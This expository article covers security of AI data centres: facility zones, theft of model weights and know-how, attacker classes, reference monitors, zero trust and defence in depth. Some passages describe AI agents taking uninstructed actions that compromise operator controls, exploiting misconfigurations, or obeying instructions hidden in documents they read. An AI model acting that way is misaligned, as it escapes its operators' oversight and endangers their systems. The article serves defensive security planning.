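# Security Layers and Monitoring in AI Data Centres

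## What an AI data centre contains and who tries to break in

An AI data centre is a facility that trains AI models and runs them for users. Training is the calculation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model from a mass of text, images or other data. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The model is stored as a very large file of learned numbers, called the model weights, so anyone who copies that file has the model. The facility also contains thousands of specialised chips, the networks that connect them, stores of data, the software administrators use to run it all, and a power and cooling plant.

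*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: access, computing, data storage and management. It adapts this scheme from NIST's earlier work on high-performance computing, the supercomputers on which scientists run simulations. Each zone is a group of machines with a common function. The controls that the operator adds between zones determine whether an intruder can move from one to another.

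### One request and one training job

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, it first reaches the access zone, where the facility meets the internet. Software there checks the customer's identity and permissions, and an AI gateway then handles the request. The gateway picks a server, counts the tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), applies rate limits to heavy users and filters out forbidden or sensitive content. It usually also logs the question and the answer.

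The request then goes to a server in the computing zone that contains accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI. The accelerators keep the model's weights in fast memory beside the processor and read them repeatedly as they produce the answer token by token. If the question concerns a company's own documents, the system may first fetch passages from the data storage zone or from a database outside the facility. The answer leaves through the gateway. Throughout, software in the management zone collects records from the other zones and searches them for anything odd, such as a prompt written to make the model ignore its instructions.

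A training job uses more of the data centre. The data arrives in bulk through a data transfer node, a machine dedicated to moving large files in and out, and goes into object storage, which is cheap and can grow to exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Other machines clean the data and cut it into tokens. A researcher logs in through the access zone and submits the job, and a scheduler in the management zone finds free accelerators and starts it. The accelerators then swap partial results across the internal network so that they all update the same model. The job periodically writes a checkpoint to storage so that it can restart from that point after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. One long run can therefore leave many copies of the weights, from various stages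 of training, in a part of the building that has little to do with serving customers.

Administrators use the management zone to configure servers, allocate storage and network capacity, and issue accounts. From there they can also reach the baseboard management controllers, small computers on the servers' motherboards that work independently of the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise at this point can spread across a whole cluster.

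Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computers, leaving the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a companion effort. NIST put most of those subjects on the agenda of its July 2026 workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*. The training job depends on all of them. An attack on the cooling can end it even if every server remains secure, and Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on power and cooling among the ways to deny service. The supply chain also includes software. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, an open-source framework for building AI models, through a malicious package named torchtriton.

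### How these sites differ from ordinary data centres

A training cluster has to behave as a single machine, whereas the servers in an ordinary data centre can mostly work independently. Most of the security problems specific to training clusters follow from this difference.

Defenders of ordinary sites concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves, and they place inspection equipment in its path. In a training cluster, the heavy traffic stays inside, between accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation finds that these networks lack the usual inspection points and that monitoring methods from office IT may be infeasible at their speeds. Lava Labs, in a list of ten risks that appears in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, adds that the links often lack encryption and carry high privileges. Some training runs now span several sites. Microsoft,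 for instance, joins data centres with dedicated fibre, so the internal network extends beyond each site, where an attacker may try to intercept its traffic.

Operators pack many accelerators into each server and rack, and each one adds firmware that an attacker could tamper with. Firmware is built-in software that runs beneath the operating system, and network cards and storage controllers run it too. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats they list, because malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

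Many operators rent the same accelerators to unrelated customers, sometimes in fractions of a chip. If the system fails to clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may read data left by the previous one. A hostile customer may also try to escape from a virtual machine, the software partition meant to contain the job, and reach the underlying server. The customer, the model's owner and the building's operator each have reason to distrust the other two. Most of these dangers are smaller in training centres with one owner and one tenant, the only kind the Foundation for American Innovation covered in its analysis.

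Hardware in clusters of this size fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can halt a run that has lasted weeks. Sabotage may therefore be mistaken for ordinary breakage. A defective chip can also get arithmetic wrong without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and the damage looks much like tampering. Stopping everything to investigate is expensive, so operators always have a reason not to.

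SecurityWeek's article concludes that the existing data centre model cannot serve as a blueprint for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation takes the more measured view that many controls in the general standards still apply, and are even foundational, but that gaps exist where those standards assume a network one can inspect or an asset someone has already defined. The second view seems better supported, since ordinary weaknesses such as a weak password are as dangerous in an AI data centre as anywhere else.

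### What there is to lose

Security engineers sort harm under three headings. Confidentiality fails when an outsider gets hold of something secret, integrity when someone alters data or a system without permission, and availability when the people who need a system cannot use it. American law defines a cybersecurity incident partly in these terms, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the standards institute and two US security agencies, repeats the definition. Applied to the assets of an AI data centre, it gives roughly this:

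| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief can run the model with none of the owner's restrictions | The model gives wrong or sabotaged answers | The service stops |
| Training data | Private or costly material leaks | Poisoned data skews every model that learns from it | Training waits, or the owner collects the data again |
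| Research code and know-how | A rival can build better models of its own | A hidden change spoils results or opens a way in | Research stalls |
| Credentials (passwords, keys) | An intruder can act as a legitimate user | An intruder can create accounts or widen their rights | Administrators cannot get in, perhaps during an attack |
| Computing time | Little, beyond what the owner is working on | Someone else's jobs run on the accelerators, or results come out wrong | Training and customer services halt |

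RAND (2024), the American research organisation, put protecting the weights first because of what they cost to produce. The computing used for training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and research. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Those are 2024 prices for models that newer ones have long overtaken, but the weights are worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one.

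Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) made a case for know-how as a target. It notes that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. Methods are also far harder to secure, because they are found in documents, chat messages and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. But they are of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. So the weights are probably the better target for a thief with modest resources, and the know-how for a rival laboratory or a state.

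RAND's 2024 study deals only with theft, so a facility could follow all its recommendations and still be vulnerable to sabotage or a shutdown. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that availability is now a national security matter, because US government and defence bodies are building AI into their work and an interruption at a data centre can put vital functions at risk.

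### Commanding, observing, refusing

A supervisory system controls other machines, as the job scheduler does when it starts and stops work on thousands of accelerators. A monitoring system gathers records, looks for signs of intrusion and alerts people or other systems. A barrier blocks access. For example, a login server is a barrier because it rejects wrong passwords, but a camera above a door is not, because it can't stop anyone from entering.

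Products rarely fit only one of these categories. The AI gateway commands when it routes a request to a server, observes when it logs the exchange, and refuses when it cuts off a customer who has exceeded the rate limit. Guo and Tomlinson call it a security chokepoint. An intruder who controls it may be able to redirect traffic, erase the record of it, and let through what the filters should have blocked, so a buyer who counts the gateway as three separate protections is mistaken.

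Monitoring systems tend to gain control over what they monitor. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to build mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an AI agent's activity when they detect an incident. This is sensible, but a monitoring system that can stop jobs is also a supervisory system, and an intruder who takes it over gains the same ability.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Most break-ins go through a few stages. The intruder gets into one machine or account, often an unimportant one, then looks for privileges that the first account lacks, such as an administrator's. They then move from machine to machine, which defenders call lateral movement, until they reach something worth stealing or damaging. In an AI data centre, an intruder might start with a researcher's stolen password, get into an administrator's account, and from there reach the storage system that holds the checkpoints.

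ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, divides an attack more finely. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, lists fourteen stages from it, from reconnaissance to the manipulation or destruction of systems. That list is slightly out of date, because MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). The change is useful to anyone who runs a monitoring system, because hiding from an alarm and disabling it call for different remedies.

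The best figures on how intruders get in come from breaches at ordinary companies. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of the cases. SecurityWeek's account of the study puts phishing (tricking people into handing over access) at 11%, an earlier compromise at 10% and stolen credentials at 9%. The victims' own staff or systems detected 52% of the breaches, and outsiders told the victims about another 34%.

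Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. These figures cover only detected intrusions, and several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Some thefts skip the early stages. An insider, for example, already has an account and perhaps the privileges too. RAND's 38 routes to the weights, grouped into nine categories, include bribery, extortion and armed break-in as well as digital methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to know-how. Real campaigns usually chain several routes. Distillation requires no break-in. A customer sends enormous numbers of ordinary-looking questions through the gateway and trains a cheaper model on the answers, producing an imitation of the original without the weights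 leaving the building.

Guo and Tomlinson list threats under fourteen headings, several of which, such as scale, data quality and compliance with privacy law, describe difficulties more than attacks. The attacks not yet mentioned here are floods of requests that demand heavy computation, prompts that trick a model into disclosing private information, poisoned datasets and models from outside suppliers, and attackers' use of AI, which shortens the time between when a flaw is published and when it is first exploited.

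### Five classes of attacker

How much protection a data centre needs depends on who is trying to break in. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which correspond to its five security levels. The figures below, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them, are upper bounds for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
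|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
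| OC4 | 100 specialists from several fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access that a state has developed over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND presents them as thresholds on a continuum. OC3 is the widest class. It includes both a senior researcher with a grudge and almost no budget and a ten-person criminal team, because RAND judges that defending against either costs about the same. The defensive measures overlap only in part, so a company that has prepared for the criminals may have done little about the researcher.

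The upper end of the scale is also less certain. The 32 experts RAND interviewed agreed much more about what attackers can do at OC1 to OC3 than at OC4 and OC5. Eight of the 38 routes looked infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for at least one of the last two. Rating a defence by the market price of the tools that would defeat it is common but misleading at this level, because a state that has already built the tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

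All five classes assume human attackers, so they don't fit AI agents, which are programs in which a model acts on its own towards a goal. Guo and Tomlinson list agents under insider threats. NIST, NSA and CISA go further and define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. (The guidance uses "super intelligence" where most people would write AI; ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the wording to a recent executive order.) If an outsider planted the instruction, for example in a text that the agent read, the agencies do not treat the agent as the primary cause. An agent's uninstructed act can still be a cybersecurity incident, for example when it breaks into another company's system. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations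 frequently. RAND's measures of money and time are of little use for such an intruder, because it already has an account and runs on the operator's own accelerators.

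## What makes a control a real barrier

An AI agent with its own account resembles the "malicious user" that worried the US Air Force in the early 1970s, an attacker who is authorised to log in. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers because separate machines were expensive. Its existing defences, such as locked rooms and encrypted lines, kept outsiders away from a computer but did not protect against someone already using it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) and a panel of specialists worked out what a defence inside the machine would need.

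### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed checking every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The permissions form a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions, such as reading or writing, in the cells. A reference monitor checks every request against this table and refuses any action not listed there. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

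The obvious danger to a control is tampering. Suppose a storage server uses a permission table to check who may read a model's checkpoints. Even if the table is correct, an intruder who controls the server's baseboard management controller can update its firmware and change how it starts, as Guo and Tomlinson describe. The intruder may then be able to replace the software that reads the table.

The second condition often fails for good practical reasons. An operator might let backup software read the disks directly because checking permissions file by file would take too long. In Anderson's scheme, any program that bypasses the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify, which most backup software probably isn't.

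A monitor that is too large may still work perfectly, but nobody can know that it does. Anderson put little faith in hiring people to attack a system as a way of finding out. A team that breaks in has found a flaw, whereas a team that fails has shown only that the state of the system's security is unknown. (At the time, no team known to the panel had failed.)

One commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so some requests escaped the hardware's check. Even if the operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It was also open to tampering, since several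 test teams had already broken in. Anderson thought similar criticisms applied to every other commercial system of the day.

Even a flawless monitor depends on other controls. Anderson assumed that these would identify users correctly and protect the building and the communication lines. If an intruder logs in with a researcher's stolen password, the monitor will give the intruder access to every file that the researcher may read.

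### Eight principles of design

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) acknowledged in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight principles, drawn from experience, that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. A design that violates a principle may still be sound, but they meant the violation as a warning that the design should be reviewed again.

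A system with fail-safe defaults refuses access unless a rule grants it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant access to a file that researchers need, the researchers complain the same day. If the system instead allows everything not on a list of refusals, and the administrator forgets an entry, everything works and nobody has a reason to report it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft on defending AI companies against the most capable states, applies the principle to the weight enclave, the isolated part of the network where systems have direct access to protected weights. Programs run there only if they have passed testing and carry a cryptographic signature, so an attack tool that the defenders have never heard of should fail to start. However, the method approves operations one at a time, and Thiergart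 and colleagues warn that an attacker may combine several approved operations to get data out. They add that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, which corresponds to Anderson's condition that no request can avoid the monitor. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to startup, shutdown, recovery and maintenance, when operators are most tempted to switch checks off. They also distrust systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval. In an AI data centre, a storage system might check a researcher's rights when her training job starts and then serve data to the job for six weeks. If she leaves the company in the second week, the approval still stands unless someone has arranged to cancel it. But cancelling it immediately may kill a job that colleagues depend on.

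Under least privilege, each person or program has only the access its task needs. A training job needs to read and write its own checkpoints but not those of other models, so an intruder who takes over the job should get one model at most. The principle also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege, and it shows an operator where internal firewalls belong. Finding out what each job needs is laborious, particularly in research, where those needs may change every week.

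Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 how this applies to computers. Once different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. In a weight enclave, for example, one engineer could write a program while another held the key that signs it. Stealing the first engineer's account would then not be enough to run hostile code. Thiergart and colleagues also want two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights themselves. The separation fails if both keys sit in the same password vault or one administrator can reset both, because an intruder then needs to compromise only that vault or that administrator.

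Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small so that people can check it line by line for unwanted ways in, which ordinary use doesn't reveal. A login server that handles only logins is easier to inspect than one that also shares files. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users. An operator can give each customer a separate store for temporary data, so that a fault in one store exposes only that customer.

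Open design means that protection shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. For example, an operator could publish its method for encrypting checkpoints and keep only the keys secret. Some military specialists agreed with the principle but still preferred to hide their designs, because secrecy makes attacks harder and more likely to be detected. The two views are compatible as long as the design would still be secure if it were published.

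The remaining principle, psychological acceptability, concerns the people who have to work with the controls. It matters most when the controls interfere with research.

### Rules, enforcement and boundaries

"Nobody may copy model weights to a laptop" is a written rule. A storage server that blocks the copy is a control that enforces the rule. A boundary is stronger still, because it enforces the rule at a point that every route must cross, including the routes administrators use for repairs.

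Saltzer and Schroeder describe written rules that discourage abuse by making people stop and judge whether they need access. But they also insist that a safeguard against mistakes gives little protection if someone can bypass it on purpose. Three cases show how easily people can mistake a weaker arrangement for a boundary.

An AI agent may have instructions to read only one project's folder, but an account that can open every folder on the system. The instructions are a written rule, even though they are inside a computer. If an attacker hides a contrary instruction in a document the agent reads, the storage system will not stop the agent from opening the other folders. Guo and Tomlinson argue that models alone cannot solve this kind of problem and that the surrounding infrastructure has to limit access. Here, the operator can restrict the account to the one folder.

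A firewall with one permitted path is better. For example, a firewall between the area where outside data arrives and the storage used for training could accept files only from a screening server, giving defenders one place to check instead of hundreds. However, the firewall checks only which machine sent a file, not whether someone has poisoned the data, so the protection is only as good as the screening. Thiergart and colleagues require physically separate staging areas, automatic screening and human review of suspicious material, but concede that even the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The management controllers on both sides may also share a second network, which attackers could use to bypass the firewall.

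The third case, a service shared by both sides of a barrier, is harder to spot. Suppose a firewall blocks all direct traffic between the office network and the weight enclave, but both use the same login service. An intruder who takes over that service from the office side can create an account that the enclave will accept. The firewall won't block this, because each side is still communicating only with the login service, as usual. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms applies here. The operator can run a separate login service for each side, or protect the shared one as strictly as the rest of the enclave. Software update, backup and monitoring services create the same problem when they have privileged access to both sides.

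### The trusted computing base

The login service in that example is part of the enclave's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Calling a part "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* points out that a part is always trusted for some particular purpose. The cooling system, for instance, is in the trusted computing base for keeping a service running, but usually not in the one for keeping the weights secret.

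An accelerator's design can change the size of the trusted computing base. An operator may want to guarantee that nobody who controls a server can read the weights in its accelerators' memory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate that memory and verify code, so the processor belongs to the base. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator controls access to its own memory, so the guarantee should hold even if an intruder has taken over the main processor.

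A smaller base is easier to defend partly because there is less to inspect. At a hundred instructions an hour, one person would need 2,000 to 3,000 hours to read GCOS III once, which is more than a year of work, and would have to start again when the manufacturer changed it. Anderson proposed putting the functions that matter for security in a small "security kernel", which people could examine separately from everything else.

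A smaller base also means fewer people to trust, because every part has people who write, maintain and supply it. Anderson feared that a programmer might leave a trap door, a hidden way to switch off the controls, so he wanted everyone who worked on the security functions to have clearance. He had the same worry about compilers, which turn a programmer's code into a program that can run.

Removing components from the trusted base makes security depend more on those that remain. An accelerator that no longer depends on the main processor, for example, depends more heavily on its own firmware and manufacturer. This is a good exchange if the remaining parts are simple enough to verify. Otherwise, the operator has a small trusted base but doesn't know how many flaws it contains.

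### Zero trust

Many office networks check people at the entrance and then let them reach a broad collection of machines. An intruder who gets past the entrance can reach them too. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, guidance from NIST, describe an alternative in which being on the internal network earns no trust, and the system checks requests for each resource separately. If a researcher wants to open a model checkpoint, the process goes roughly like this:

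1. **Identity.** The system confirms who is asking, preferably with a second proof in addition to a password. It also takes account of the program that makes the request on her behalf.
2. **Device.** It examines her laptop. Does the company manage it, has it installed the latest security fixes, and does it have known flaws? A correct password from an unknown laptop may not be enough.
3. **Policy decision.** A program called the policy engine combines these facts with the rules for that checkpoint and with circumstances such as the time, her location and her usual behaviour. It grants or refuses the request and records the result.
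4. **Enforcement.** A second program, the policy administrator, issues any credential needed for the session and tells the enforcement point, for example a gateway in front of the storage system, to open the connection. The gateway monitors the connection and closes it if the administrator withdraws approval.

Permission to open one resource doesn't automatically extend to another. Checks may also recur during the session, for instance when her behaviour becomes unusual.

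Rose and colleagues compare the area behind the enforcement point to an airport departure hall, where everyone who has passed security counts as safe. They want to keep this area as small as possible by putting the enforcement point close to the resource. In a training cluster, there is probably a limit to how small the area can be, because thousands of accelerators exchange partial results continuously, far too fast for a policy engine to check each exchange. Thiergart and colleagues propose that accelerators in a weight enclave authenticate each other before they exchange data, but after that they have to trust each other for a while.

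Zero trust looks like Anderson's monitor applied to a network, though it meets his conditions less strictly. Rose and colleagues accept a check made "sometime recently", which is the kind of remembered approval that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The policy engine draws on device records, threat reports and other outside sources, so the trusted computing base is large.

Guo and Tomlinson overstate the case when they claim that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. Rose and colleagues warn that a compromised policy administrator could open resources that the rules would otherwise deny, and that anyone able to edit the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes. An intruder with a valid account can still reach whatever that account is allowed to use, at least until the intruder's behaviour looks odd. Software agents are a particular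 weakness because they may log in with a single key where a person would need two proofs of identity, and an attacker may trick them into using their privileges on the attacker's behalf. Zero trust should make lateral movement much harder, which is a good reason to adopt it, but the accounts with access to the weights then become the obvious targets.

### When strict checks slow research

Researchers work by trying things quickly, and waiting for approval slows them down. Critics of strict controls argue that people under pressure will find ways round them, so a strict site may be less secure than one with milder rules that everybody follows.

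Saltzer and Schroeder included psychological acceptability among their principles, meaning that protection should be easy enough for users to apply correctly out of habit and should match how they think about what they are protecting. A researcher who wants a colleague to see one dataset until Friday should be able to request just that. If she has to translate the request into a dozen permission codes, she will make errors, or she will grant access to everything and forget to revoke it.

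People cannot get around a true boundary, so when it frustrates them they ask for exceptions. Fail-safe defaults regularly frustrate people because every mistake in the rules shows up as a refusal. The quick remedy is to grant more access than the task requires, so an operator has to choose where strictness is worth the trouble. Rose and colleagues give the example of cutting a resource off from the network and allowing access only from a directly connected terminal. They consider this disproportionate in most cases and likely to stop people from working.

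Thiergart and colleagues divide the site into a weight enclave and a larger research network outside it. In the enclave, they ban interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results at once, and all code must pass testing and signing before it runs. The research network is itself cut off from the internet. People and AI models can use it to run experiments that have not passed the full human review, but only in confined environments with few privileges and no direct access to the weights.

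This seems the best answer to the objection, since most experiments can then go ahead without the slowest checks. But training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and research into a model's inner workings all need the weights, so the people who do this work would bear nearly all of the burden. Their requests for exceptions would also be the most dangerous to grant. The draft is meant for facilities that could reach this level of security in 2028 or 2029, and it is still uncertain whether these researchers would put up with its rules.

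## Defence in depth: when a second layer helps

The enclave's barrier can have gaps because of an exception for a researcher who needs the weights, a mistyped firewall rule, or an undiscovered flaw. Defence in depth means arranging several layers so that a failure in one does not expose the asset. A layer is a control, or a group of controls, that an intruder must defeat separately from the others. For example, the weights have three layers if a thief with a researcher's password still needs a second person's approval to open the storage, and a network device still limits how much data can leave. These controls count as only one layer if the same password also lets the thief give the approval and lift the limit.

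### Where the idea came from

Defence in depth is a military term for preparing several positions, one behind another, so that an attacker loses time and strength at each. An army that holds a single line can lose everything behind it once the enemy breaks through at one point.

Nuclear engineers adopted defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017), a paper from the French electricity company EDF. The International Atomic Energy Agency set out the mature version in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually known as INSAG-10. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel itself, its cladding, the closed cooling circuit and the containment. Most of the five levels of defence are meant to protect these barriers. Early schemes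 had three levels, and engineers added more as they learned from the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

The right-hand column below gives rough counterparts for a data centre that protects model weights.

| Level | Aim in a reactor | Rough counterpart for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Sound configuration, few privileges, prompt repairs |
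| 2 | Detect failures and return to normal operation | Staff notice a strange login and suspend the account |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | The enclave keeps out an intruder who already controls the office network |
| 4 | Stop a severe accident from getting worse | A cap on outgoing data keeps most of the weights inside |
| 5 | Reduce the harm outside the plant | The company warns those whom the theft puts at risk |

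The comparison is weakest at the fifth level. The authorities can shelter or evacuate people after a radioactive release, but nobody can recall a copied file. Protection against theft therefore depends almost entirely on the first four levels.

INSAG-10 calls the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it, so designers keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. INSAG-10 also rejects the argument that a plant may keep running without one of its defences because it has others. A data centre operator who switches off a troublesome firewall and trusts the remaining layers is making the same argument. The doctrine is still current, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

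The best-known model of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, by the British psychologist James Reason. Each defence is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The holes open, close and move as people make mistakes or change settings. Some come from mistakes made at the time, and others from decisions that designers and managers made years earlier. One such decision can put a hole in the same place in several slices. The model shows why imperfect defences are worth having, but not how likely the holes are to line up.

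Computer security borrowed the term "defence in depth", and the builders of secure sites use a similar one. Thiergart and colleagues ask for "Security in Depth" around the most sensitive rooms, meaning layered controls that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach those rooms.

### Copies and products

Redundancy, or having several copies of the same component, works well against chance breakdowns, because a second cooling pump probably won't burn out on the same day as the first. It does much less against a design flaw, since every copy has the flaw. Two identical firewalls in a row will survive a failed power supply, but an attacker who knows how to get through the first can get through the second the same way.

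*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) illustrates this with the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers everywhere rely on to find addresses. Any one of them can keep the service going. Physically attacking the buildings of all 13 would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so would guessing a different strong password for each server. But if a hacker found a back door common to all of them, breaking into the other 12 would take hardly any extra effort. And if corrupting a single server were enough to corrupt the whole set, having 13 would only give the attacker more targets.

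A backup checkpoint of a model's weights protects against a failed disk, so it improves availability. But a thief needs only one copy, so each backup makes confidentiality harder to keep unless the operator guards it as strictly as the original.

Buying more products doesn't necessarily add layers either. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that fences, sensors and doors aren't independent layers, because they all depend on somebody responding to the intruder they detect or delay. If no guards come, they only make the theft take longer. Similarly, a data centre may install three kinds of detection software but send all their alarms to one analyst on the night shift. The extra software improves detection, but an attacker who can keep the analyst busy can get past all three.

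### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that each of four layers fails to stop an intruder one time in ten, and that the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. The chance that all four fail is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, each new layer divides the risk by ten.

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that defeats several layers at once. Reliability engineers have a simple way to include it:

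P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here P is the chance that every layer fails, n is the number of layers, and p is the chance that a given layer fails. β (beta) is the share of a layer's failures whose cause also defeats all the other layers. The first term, βp, is the chance that this common cause occurs. The second is the chance that each of the n layers fails for its own separate reason. The formula is approximate because adding the terms double-counts the rare cases in which both happen.

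With p = 0.1, β = 0.1 and n = 4, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.09⁴, or about 0.00007, so the total is about one in 100. If just a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause, all four layers are therefore about 100 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

The next table gives the chance that all layers fail, still with p = 0.1.

| Number of layers | No common cause (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
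|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the last column, the second layer helps a lot and the third still helps, but further layers add almost nothing. Going from three layers to ten improves the odds only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 100. Three layers with β = 0.01 are about five times better than ten layers with β = 0.1. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that redundancy cannot bring the risk below the probability of the common cause.

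The formula is crude because it assumes that all layers are equally strong and that a common cause defeats all of them, whereas a real one may defeat only two of four. Nobody knows β for a typical data centre, and even in the nuclear industry the IAEA lists common-cause effects among the things that are hard to quantify. The numbers are useful for comparing designs, but they don't give the risk at any real site.

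Independence also makes it possible to check each layer separately. INSAG-10 observes that when a plant has several independent levels, each needs only moderate reliability, so each fails often enough for engineers to learn its failure rate from experience. A team could estimate the failure rate of a layer that fails one time in ten from perhaps a hundred trials, but would need tens of thousands to show that a single barrier fails only one time in 10,000. This approach works only if the layers are independent.

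### Twenty-seven versions of one program

One way to try to get independence is to have different people do the work separately. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. The computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted, and the researchers used a different set for each one so that the tests wouldn't remove the same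 faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when chance would have produced about two, so bad habits learned at the same university were not the explanation.

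The students had made the same mistakes separately. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common errors.

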